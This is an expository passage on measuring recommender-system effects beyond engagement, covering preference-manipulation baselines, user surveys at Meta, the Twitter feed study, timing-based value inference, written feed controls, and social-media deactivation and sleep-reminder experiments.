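The baseline test gives the same result in every row because it measures only the size of the change. In their later paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues criticise Zhu and colleagues for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. They point out that people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. In their own earlier method, Carroll and colleagues use the baseline more cautiously, to flag policies for further investigation.

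Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the baseline to limit how far a policy may shift preferences. At each time t, they measure the distance Δₜ between the preferences expected under the policy and those expected under a baseline policy. Every Δₜ must stay below one threshold, and their sum over the whole period must stay within a budget. A lasting change therefore counts against the budget again at each time step. If the listener's love of jazz puts them 0.5 from the baseline each month and the budget is 3, the service has used it up after six months, even if it stopped promoting jazz after the first. The formula also compares averages, so an evaluator would have to apply it to each user separately. Sparr's polarising policy moved people to −0.8 and 0.8, and those movements would largely cancel out in an average over all users.

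The measured change also depends on the baseline. Random recommendations would include some jazz, a rival service might offer none, and without any service the listener might have picked up the taste from a friend. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline involves an implicit value judgement, because people's "natural" path could itself lead to more extreme politics. Kanwal and Tran suggest different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor for educational software. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves something like addiction. With that baseline, a service that helped someone lose their taste for gambling videos would count as exceeding its limit.

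Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the random baseline because it doesn't account for whether users welcome the change in their preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also care how their tastes change, so Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should ask for consent before it recommends something likely to change a user's tastes. Film classifications similarly warn viewers about a film's content.

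This test separates the glad listeners from the others, but the result depends on when the service asks. Kanwal and Tran judge the whole path by the person's final preferences, but by then the listener already loves jazz and may approve for that reason. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but concede that a recommender could target those too. Asking in both January and June makes such a change easier to detect. It doesn't settle what to do if the listener would have refused in January and is delighted in June. Carroll and colleagues, who also suggest asking users, warn that some wishes conflict with the company's interests and that other wishes may be unethical to respect. For example, a person might want to become more hostile to a minority.

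The covertness and endorsement tests differ most sharply over the fourth listener, who knew what the service was doing and objected. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees, coercion if they know and don't agree, and manipulation if they are unaware of it. But Ashton and Franklin hold that people can know exactly how something is manipulating them and still be manipulated. The disagreement is partly about words, since neither side thinks the fourth case is harmless, but it also affects what a company would have to do. On the covertness view, announcing the promotion of jazz would deal with the charge of manipulation, whereas Ashton and Franklin would still want the listener's permission.

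Covertness is also hard to measure. Few people know how a recommender ranks items or what its designers trained it to increase, so nearly every recommendation is covert in some sense, perhaps including those the first listener asked for. An evaluator could ask people whether the service had tried to get them into jazz, but the question may lead them to say yes. People may also be wrong about this, and so may the designers, who don't fully understand what the model has learned to do.

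### What a platform would have to supply

| Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Inferred shifts from a trusted path | Every list shown and every choice made, under varied policies; a choice formula that predicts new choices well; an agreed reference policy |
| Manipulation Score and Preference Shift | The ranking model's raw output, the full catalogue, and users' preferences from before their first recommendation |
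| Park's comparison, extended to changes over time | Dated versions of stated preferences, a record of what appeared on screen in every part of the app, and reading time |
| Endorsement on reflection | Users' answers before and after the change |
| Covertness | Evidence of what users understood, and of what the policy was trained to do and learned to do |

Users' initial preferences are the hardest data to get. No one can go back and ask a ten-year customer what they liked before joining. New users can't rate millions of tracks, but a service could ask them about a sample. Platforms rarely give outside researchers the access they need, and have little reason to help produce evidence of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that even Twitter, which had published parts of its algorithm, had not released the trained models' weights, which an audit for manipulation would need most.

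A company could avoid much of the modelling by running an experiment. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hidden, an evaluator can compare the choices people make in the same fixed situation. The company could randomly assign listeners to the new policy or the baseline for three months, then offer everyone an identical list of tracks, including those who had stopped using the service. If jazz made up 30% of choices in the new-policy group and 12% in the baseline group, the policy would have raised jazz's share by 18 percentage points relative to the baseline. The experiment couldn't distinguish listeners who had acquired a taste for jazz from those who had discovered one they already had.

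## Asking users what they value

The experiment with identical lists would show what listeners choose, but to learn whether they are glad of the change, the company has to ask them. Large platforms already survey their users, usually about a single post or video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of the seven platforms present said they were using such surveys.

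### From an answer to a ranking score

People answer too few questions for a platform to rank by the answers directly. Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, therefore uses them to train a model that predicts what people would have said about other videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Each day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
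2. It weights the answers to correct for differences between the people who respond and everyone else.
3. It reduces each answer to yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of what the user will do.
4. For each video that Reels might show, the small model estimates the probability of a match.
5. The ranking formula includes this estimate, so likely matches move up a little and unlikely ones move down.

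The weighting in step 2 matters because heavy users may be much more willing to respond. As an invented example, suppose Facebook surveys 10,000 heavy users and 10,000 light users, and 10% of the heavy users and 2% of the light users answer. If half of the heavy users who answer report a match and a fifth of the light ones do, the raw share of matches is 540 out of 1,200, or 45%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate gives 35%, the average of the two groups. The correction works only for differences the company has recorded. If the most irritated light users always close the survey, the weighted result will still overstate how contented light users are.

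Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, give the formula for step 5 in a similar system built at Meta. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, the final score is

- base score + α, if p is above 0.76
- base score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
- the base score otherwise.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with a base score of 0.60 rises to 0.65 if p is 0.80 and falls to 0.50 if p is 0.18. The researchers based the cut-offs on how much they trusted the predictions. About 80% of the predictions that lead to a boost were correct, compared with only about 60% of those that lead to a demotion.

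### What improved on Reels

Meta tested how well its older rule for guessing interests from behaviour predicted survey answers, and how well the model trained on surveys did. Social Media Today reported that the surveys raised the match between Reels recommendations and users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. But those two figures are different measures, and neither is the share of recommendations that people liked.

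| Measure | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos predicted to match, the share users said did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos users said matched, the share the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and the figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy. These rates also make it possible to work out how many of the surveyed videos counted as matches. Both columns imply about 39%. For every 1,000 surveyed videos, the results would be roughly:

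| Prediction and answer | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Predicted no match, but the user reported one | 215 | 133 |
| Predicted no match, and the user agreed | 416 | 456 |

A method that predicted "no match" every time would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rule. The survey model is an improvement, though it still misses a third of the videos that people said matched their interests.

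A separate A/B test with more than 10 million people measured the effect on users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If about 39% of videos had been matches beforehand, a 5.4% increase would bring the share to about 41%. Meta also reports better retention, so in this case engagement, retention and survey ratings all improved under the same policy.

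A video can match someone's interests without doing them any good. A person trying to give up gambling might truthfully say that a betting video matches their interests "a great deal". The user who stayed up until 3 a.m. might have given several of the videos a 4 at the time and still regretted the session the next morning. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only one recommendation, not the rest of the session.

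Some platforms ask users about their whole last session when they next open the app, which would let the 3 a.m. user report the regret. But broad questions like this are hard to use for choosing between policies. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't move overall satisfaction enough for an experiment to detect reliably. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Answers to questions about a specific experience, such as bullying, change more and can reveal harm that automatic classifiers miss.

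### Which question to ask

Answers depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop had often found large differences between answers to whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low bar, which a mediocre video can pass as easily as a good one. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

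Even when a question is well worded, people's answers are hard to predict from their behaviour. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful across billions of recommendations. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In *USM* (2024), a survey model corrected for response bias reduced user reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% on a live platform.

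Companies also choose questions based on what the answers predict. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries. They first used people's past and current behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day, and then added the answer to one question.

| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
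| Plus whether the video was worth their time | 78.0% |
| Plus whether it matched their interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how likely they were to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. The two middle results don't prove that value and retention are unrelated, because one video may be a poor indicator of a person's whole day and people's ratings are noisy. But they are evidence against using next-day return as a substitute for asking people whether their time was well spent. In the Reels test, however, ranking by predicted interest raised retention, even though people's interest answers did not help predict it here.

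Bakhshi and colleagues then used the question about returning in a live ranking system. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%, so people seem to have seen less that they disliked. But someone who can't stay away from an app can truthfully say they are very likely to return. A company that selects its survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to get another proxy for retention.

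### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the service was down 3% after ten days and still falling. Twitter users in a long-running comparison group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected. If behaviour revealed what people want, the engagement-ranked feed would clearly be better for them.

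For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

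The algorithm's ranking increased use of Twitter, and people said they wanted its tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they said they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations).

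Next, the researchers simulated a feed for each participant by keeping the ten tweets they had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

People may therefore endorse content that makes them more hostile, or that harms somebody else. To prevent this, a designer would need a standard besides the user's approval. In one variation, Milli and colleagues kept the users' ratings but broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side. It worked because many tweets had the same rating, so the designer rarely had to overrule users' ratings.

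The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. With a larger supply, people might have chosen civil posts from the other side. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study didn't follow them over time.

The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them, as in the experiment on X described earlier. Surveys have the same problem. If asked in June, the jazz listener will report an interest in jazz, whether or not the recommender caused it. A policy that plans ahead to maximise predicted survey ratings would also be rewarded for making its users easier to please, because such users give higher ratings.

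### What people ideally want to read

Changing the question can bring users' answers closer to their reflective desires. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, then used the answers to train two recommenders. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles and were then recommended one of ten others, which was either the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one.

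Participants could choose the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that differences in who clicked would not affect the comparison of reactions. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

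| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The recommender that left people feeling better off would score worse on CTR. Whether it was better for their welfare depends partly on the account of welfare. The ideal recommendations do better if welfare consists in satisfying reflective desires, but a hedonist would count the lower enjoyment against them unless they led to more pleasure later. Khambatta and colleagues did not measure later effects. They also did not observe whether anyone came back, so the small advantage in willingness to use the service again is weak evidence about attrition.

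The trade-off was fairly favourable. Among people in the training study for whom the recommenders chose different articles, switching to the ideal recommendation lowered how much they actually wanted to read the article by 4.4 points out of 100 and raised how much they ideally wanted to read it by 14.8 points. The gain might be smaller in a typical feed, because the researchers had picked the ten articles by the size of the gap between actual and ideal preferences.

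People may also give the answer that sounds respectable. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who never acted on the finance tips might still say that the tips made them better off.

### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Platforms would need surveys less if they could infer from behaviour what users value on reflection. In the two-selves model, session length can't separate the items users want from those they consume on impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose using the times at which people return instead. They assume that a session full of moreish content draws people back for only a short while, whereas a useful session does so for longer.

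In their model, a user has a basic rate of visiting, μ, and every past session adds to it. If s is the time since a session, that session adds

a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s).

The first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of utility, meaning what the user values on reflection. Their sizes, a₁ and a₂, depend on what the user saw. They fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and in the model, β₁ must be larger than β₂.

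Suppose time is in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the paper's simulations. Take a moreish session with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful one with the two values swapped. (These values are invented.) The sessions raise the rate of visits per day by the following amounts:

| Time since the session | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 6 hours | 0.67 | 0.46 |
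| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly causes 0.5 extra visits on average, so the timing of those visits would distinguish the sessions, but their number would not. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the visit times and the content of each session are enough to estimate both effects. A recommender could then rank items by their estimated utility. In simulations, this achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by a mixture of utility and moreishness could lose about half of it when the two conflicted even slightly.

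The method depends on the effects of impulse fading faster than those of utility. When the researchers gave both effects the same rate of decay, the method could no longer separate what users found useful from what made them want more. If a habit lasted longer than the benefit of a useful session, the method would count the habit as utility. The models of addiction described earlier make this a serious possibility, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

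The proof also requires that what users see does not depend on when they visited before. Real recommenders usually break this condition because they learn from each visit. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions (1,024 sequences of 1,000 each) to learn a single user's preferences. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but they have tested the method only on synthetic data.

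A platform that only wanted more visits would not need to separate the two effects. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in their model, one way to maximise daily active users is to make each session so enticing that people keep returning on impulse.

### Instructions in the user's own words

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) notes that some users already change what they click to influence later recommendations. Their clicks therefore partly reflect their beliefs about the algorithm. Shirali's music listener, for example, had to turn down songs they liked to get calmer ones. Users can steer recommendations with less effort by writing what they want.

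Instagram let American users add and remove Reels topics in December 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Launches Reels Algorithm Controls to US Users*. Facebook went further in October 2026 by letting people describe what they wanted more or less of in Feed and Reels, with changes taking effect in the same session, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). A language model interprets the text, and the ranking system combines that interpretation with what it has inferred from behaviour. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that users can influence their feeds this way, but the ranking system still determines what they see.

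Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe one way to combine the two. A language model judges how well sample items fit sample requests, and a faster model learns to imitate those judgements. The ranking score is then

engagement score + w × (fit with the request),

where w is a weight that the platform, or perhaps the user, can set. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating service, this increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, without reducing engagement. The study was too small and short to show how such requests would work over months of use.

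The weight decides what happens when a request conflicts with clicks. Suppose someone asks for fewer disaster videos and more local news. A disaster video has an engagement score of 0.60 and a fit of 0, and a local story has 0.45 and 1. (The figures are invented, and Meta has not published a formula for its version.)

| Situation | Disaster video | Local story | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Disaster video |
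| w = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Local story |
| w = 0.2, after the user opens several disaster videos | 0.70 | 0.65 | Disaster video |

In the last row, the request still applies but no longer changes which item comes first. Platforms typically choose such weights through A/B tests, as *CTRL-Rec* notes. If a company judges those tests by clicks, it will tend to choose a low weight whenever people ask for things they click on less.

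Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that a clear request to remove or pause a topic should hold for its stated period, even if the user reads a related article. Trattner's example is someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing the topic. If a user only asks to see less of something, the service could still adapt to their later behaviour, provided it explains this. An auditor could check whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often.

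Earlier controls often had limited effects. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that "Show Less" temporarily lowers a reel's ranking score. Meta does not specify in its 2026 announcement how long a written instruction lasts or how much weight it has against later clicks. Those clicks may not mean that a user has changed their mind, since Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. But an instruction can go out of date, and someone who has forgotten a request made last year may wonder why a topic has disappeared.

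Most people may never write out what they want from a recommender. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe estimated that at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. They thought language models could make controls more flexible, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

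## Measuring wellbeing and harm by experiment

Surveys and written instructions record what people say they want from a feed. Researchers can test whether a service makes people's lives better or worse by randomly assigning some of them to stop using it, use it less or see a different version, then comparing how the groups feel.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media, which ran before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered 27% of the participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures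 the effect of five more weeks away.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Some people had logged back in early, so the estimates below are adjusted to show the effect of staying away completely.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the combined mood index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
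| The same, adjusted for the study's 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Change in time on the service (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Change in time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | no significant change |

These effects are small, equivalent on average to about four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect, which is less certain, is 15%.

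The last row shows that people who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three quarters of it. The experiment therefore mostly compares these services with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, which participants used instead. It provides little evidence about the effect of using the phone less.

The estimated effects also varied between groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and not statistically significant. The effect of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences need to be confirmed in another experiment.

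*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that people who deactivated Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would weigh that loss against the improvement in mood.

When users are better off without a service, measuring attrition treats their gain as a loss. If a change to Instagram's ranking led a young woman to quit, and she felt better afterwards, her departure would count against the change in an A/B test. If she moved to TikTok, the move would count in TikTok's favour. The experiment doesn't show how many people are in her position, because a small average gain can come from slight improvements for most people or large ones for a few.

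Another serious objection concerns selection. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 600 completed the study. Everyone who completed it had been willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Someone who relies on Facebook to keep in touch with family might have refused, and would probably have lost more by leaving. Weighting the sample corrects only for characteristics the researchers recorded.

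Five weeks may also be too short for new habits to form or for old contacts to fade. The election is a smaller concern than it seems, because the effects were not significantly larger for politically active people. But participants knew they were being paid to stay away, which may have influenced their answers. Seven earlier, smaller experiments also found a larger average effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

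Despite these problems, the experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Users who would prefer that a platform did not exist

Economists often measure the value of a free service by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. That amount depends on what everybody else is doing. Take a student whose friends all use an app, and suppose the student's situation is worth the following amounts per month (the figures are invented):

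| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including the student | −$10 |
| Everyone has it except the student | −$60 |

The student would need $50 a month to quit the app if no one else did, so the app's benefit by the standard measure is $50 a month. Yet the student would pay up to $10 for the app not to exist.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students' choices had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, both platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers included the harm a platform does to people who don't use it, the estimated benefit became negative. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports a sample of more than 1,000 American students and defines a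 product market trap as a product that many people feel pressure to use because others do, though they would prefer it did not exist.

Attrition misses this harm because the student in the example never leaves. The same problem arises in the two-selves model, where people put up with a bad feed to get messages from friends, but here the users as a group make it hard to leave. College students may feel more pressure to stay than most people, so the result may not apply to older users.

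The trap also means that deactivation experiments may understate the benefit of everyone leaving together, because they measure what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay. Users could collectively prefer to be without a platform even if its ranking policy were excellent, so a trap does not show that the recommender is bad.

### Cutting down without leaving

Many people want to use a service less without giving it up. In an earlier experiment, Allcott and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments.

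The first paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, people still used these apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, which is evidence of habit formation. A policy that increases use this month may therefore also increase it next month, even if the later recommendations are no better, so part of a rise in retention may come from habit.

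The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. They got no reward for doing so, but 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using the feature to the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who are content with how much they use an app have little reason to pay for a way to limit it.

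The researchers use these responses and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade, and it varies widely between people. In their 2026 account of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues put it below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

The payments improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. The limits had a smaller effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

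The experiment took place early in the pandemic. Its surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their goals, so a feature hidden in a settings menu would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the limits helped people do what they had planned, and a company that judged the feature by viewing time would count that help as a 16% loss. Attrition would not reflect the effect unless people also left.

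Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may provide benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion. But estimates of such benefits usually take other people's use as given, an assumption Bursztyn and colleagues reject.

### Ranking trials that record wellbeing

Designers usually choose between two rankings, not between a feed and no feed, and few public experiments have measured how the choice of ranking affects wellbeing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose effects on political attitudes appeared earlier, is an exception. Stray and colleagues preregistered mental health as one of their ten main outcomes, and they found no effect on wellbeing across their five rankings.

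That result doesn't rule out a small effect. About 3,700 people answered the final survey, and roughly 29% of the whole sample was in the control group. If the researchers had compared only those final answers, the difference would have had a standard error of about

√(1/1,090 + 1/2,650) = 0.036

standard deviations. An effect would then have to be about 0.10 to have an 80% chance of detection, which is larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. The actual analysis also used people's earlier answers, so it was probably more sensitive than this. The rankings were also a weak treatment, because they changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

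The trial's six-month length is a strength. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so six months should be long enough to show the effect after they have adjusted.

Their most promising ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage. It reduced partisan hostility by 0.042 standard deviations and increased trust in others, with no significant rise in bad experiences. As with the five rankings overall, time spent appeared to fall on Facebook but rise on X. If the two companies judged this ranking by time spent, they could therefore reach opposite decisions, even if its social effects were the same on both platforms.

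### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the field experiment mentioned earlier. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to bed earlier by asking 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform added a fixed bonus to the reminder videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. The campaign lasted from 29 April to 6 May, and the researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group.

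| During the campaign | Change |
|---|---|
| Time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% |
| Total time in the app | +2.18% |
| Total length of videos played | +2.71% |
| Time watching live streams | no significant change |

The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use remained about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

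The researchers explain the result by what the recommender learned:

1. Before the campaign, it underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any.
2. The bonus put a celebrity in front of these users, and some of them watched.
3. The recommender treated this as evidence of interest. The message of the video made no difference, because the ranking responds to what people watch.
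4. After the bonus ended, the updated feed suited these users better, so they stayed longer.

They call this forced exploration. It resembles the Yahoo module's practice of trying articles that look inferior, except that here nobody intended to explore.

Several findings fit this account. After the campaign, the feed contained more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books, cars and the military. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Live streams, which the boosted feed did not rank, showed no change, and neither did users who never opened the app at night and so couldn't receive the bonus.

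Other findings leave room for doubt. The celebrity category's share of recommendations rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% during the campaign, or about one extra celebrity video every eight days for someone shown 400 videos a day. Most of the effect would therefore have to come from better choices within categories. People did watch a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, but the researchers couldn't observe how the recommender had changed its estimates.

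The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small intervention. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, night-time use rose by 93% among people who saw one because of the campaign. Random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The researchers can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply acted as advertisements for the platform.

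### Why the extra use doesn't settle the question

If the researchers are right, the recommender got better at finding videos that people would watch. As in the two-selves model, the logs can't show whether people, on reflection, wanted the extra viewing.

A nurse on a night-shift break at 3 a.m. probably benefits from finding better videos, but a parent who has to be up at six is probably worse off for watching, even if the videos are good. The platform ran the campaign because it thought late-night use was unhealthy, and the campaign failed by that standard. But the study did not measure sleep or ask people how they felt, so the effect on welfare is unknown.

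The campaign would have scored well on engagement metrics whichever of these users was more typical. The platform also expected lost sleep to drive people away eventually, but use stayed the same or rose in the eight weeks after the campaign.

### Looking for harm directly

In the sleep-reminder experiment, an increase that was clear in the hourly breakdown was barely visible in total use. **Night-time use** is therefore a more specific warning sign than viewing time. The level of night-time use is hard to interpret because some people who are awake at 3 a.m. work shifts or have insomnia. An increase in a randomised test is more informative, because both groups contain about the same number of these people. A company would still have to ask users whether the extra use replaced sleep.

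**Failed attempts to cut down** distinguish compulsive use from enthusiasm better than time spent does. Before their experiment on time limits, Allcott and colleagues found that about 40% of participants wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change. More than a third said they often or always used their phone for longer than they intended. Most thought their phone improved their life, but 19% thought it made their life worse.

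Such answers can also change within weeks. Both the payments and the time limits reduced reports of losing sleep, using the phone mindlessly and finding it hard to put down, though neither had a significant effect on happiness. A company that asked only about happiness could have missed the improvement.

A service's logs already contain some evidence of failed attempts to quit or cut back. The service could count how often people override limits they set for themselves, or delete the app and reinstall it within a few days. Someone who deletes an app three times in a month and always comes back may be struggling to quit, but they count as retained in the monthly attrition rate.

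**Unwanted exposure** means seeing things one would rather not have seen, such as abuse or graphic violence. Researchers can ask people about recent bad experiences or use software to classify what appeared in their feeds. Average exposure can hide how harm is distributed across users. Suppose 1% of recommendations are harmful under each of two policies. Under the first, every user sees one harmful item in 100. Under the second, 98% of users see none, and for the other 2%, half of the feed is harmful. Someone in that 2% could have an eating disorder and a feed full of dieting videos. Reporting how many users exceed some level of exposure would reveal the difference.

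An average effect can hide harm to a vulnerable group. If a policy worsens mood by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.02, which is too small for most experiments to detect. To find the harm, researchers have to choose the groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. If a group makes up a tenth of users, an experiment that samples all users at random needs about ten times as many participants as one that recruits only from that group to include the same number of its members. Evidence about children is especially limited because the experiments on deactivation and time limits included only adults.

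### What regulators and auditors examine

Regulators have begun to treat compulsive use as a risk that platforms must manage. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes any final decision. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

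Both cases raise the question of how to tell an addictive feature from one that people simply enjoy. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. An experiment could apply this test by asking people in the morning whether they want videos to play automatically that night. If many said no but watched for longer when given the feature anyway, the extra viewing would be poor evidence that it benefited them.

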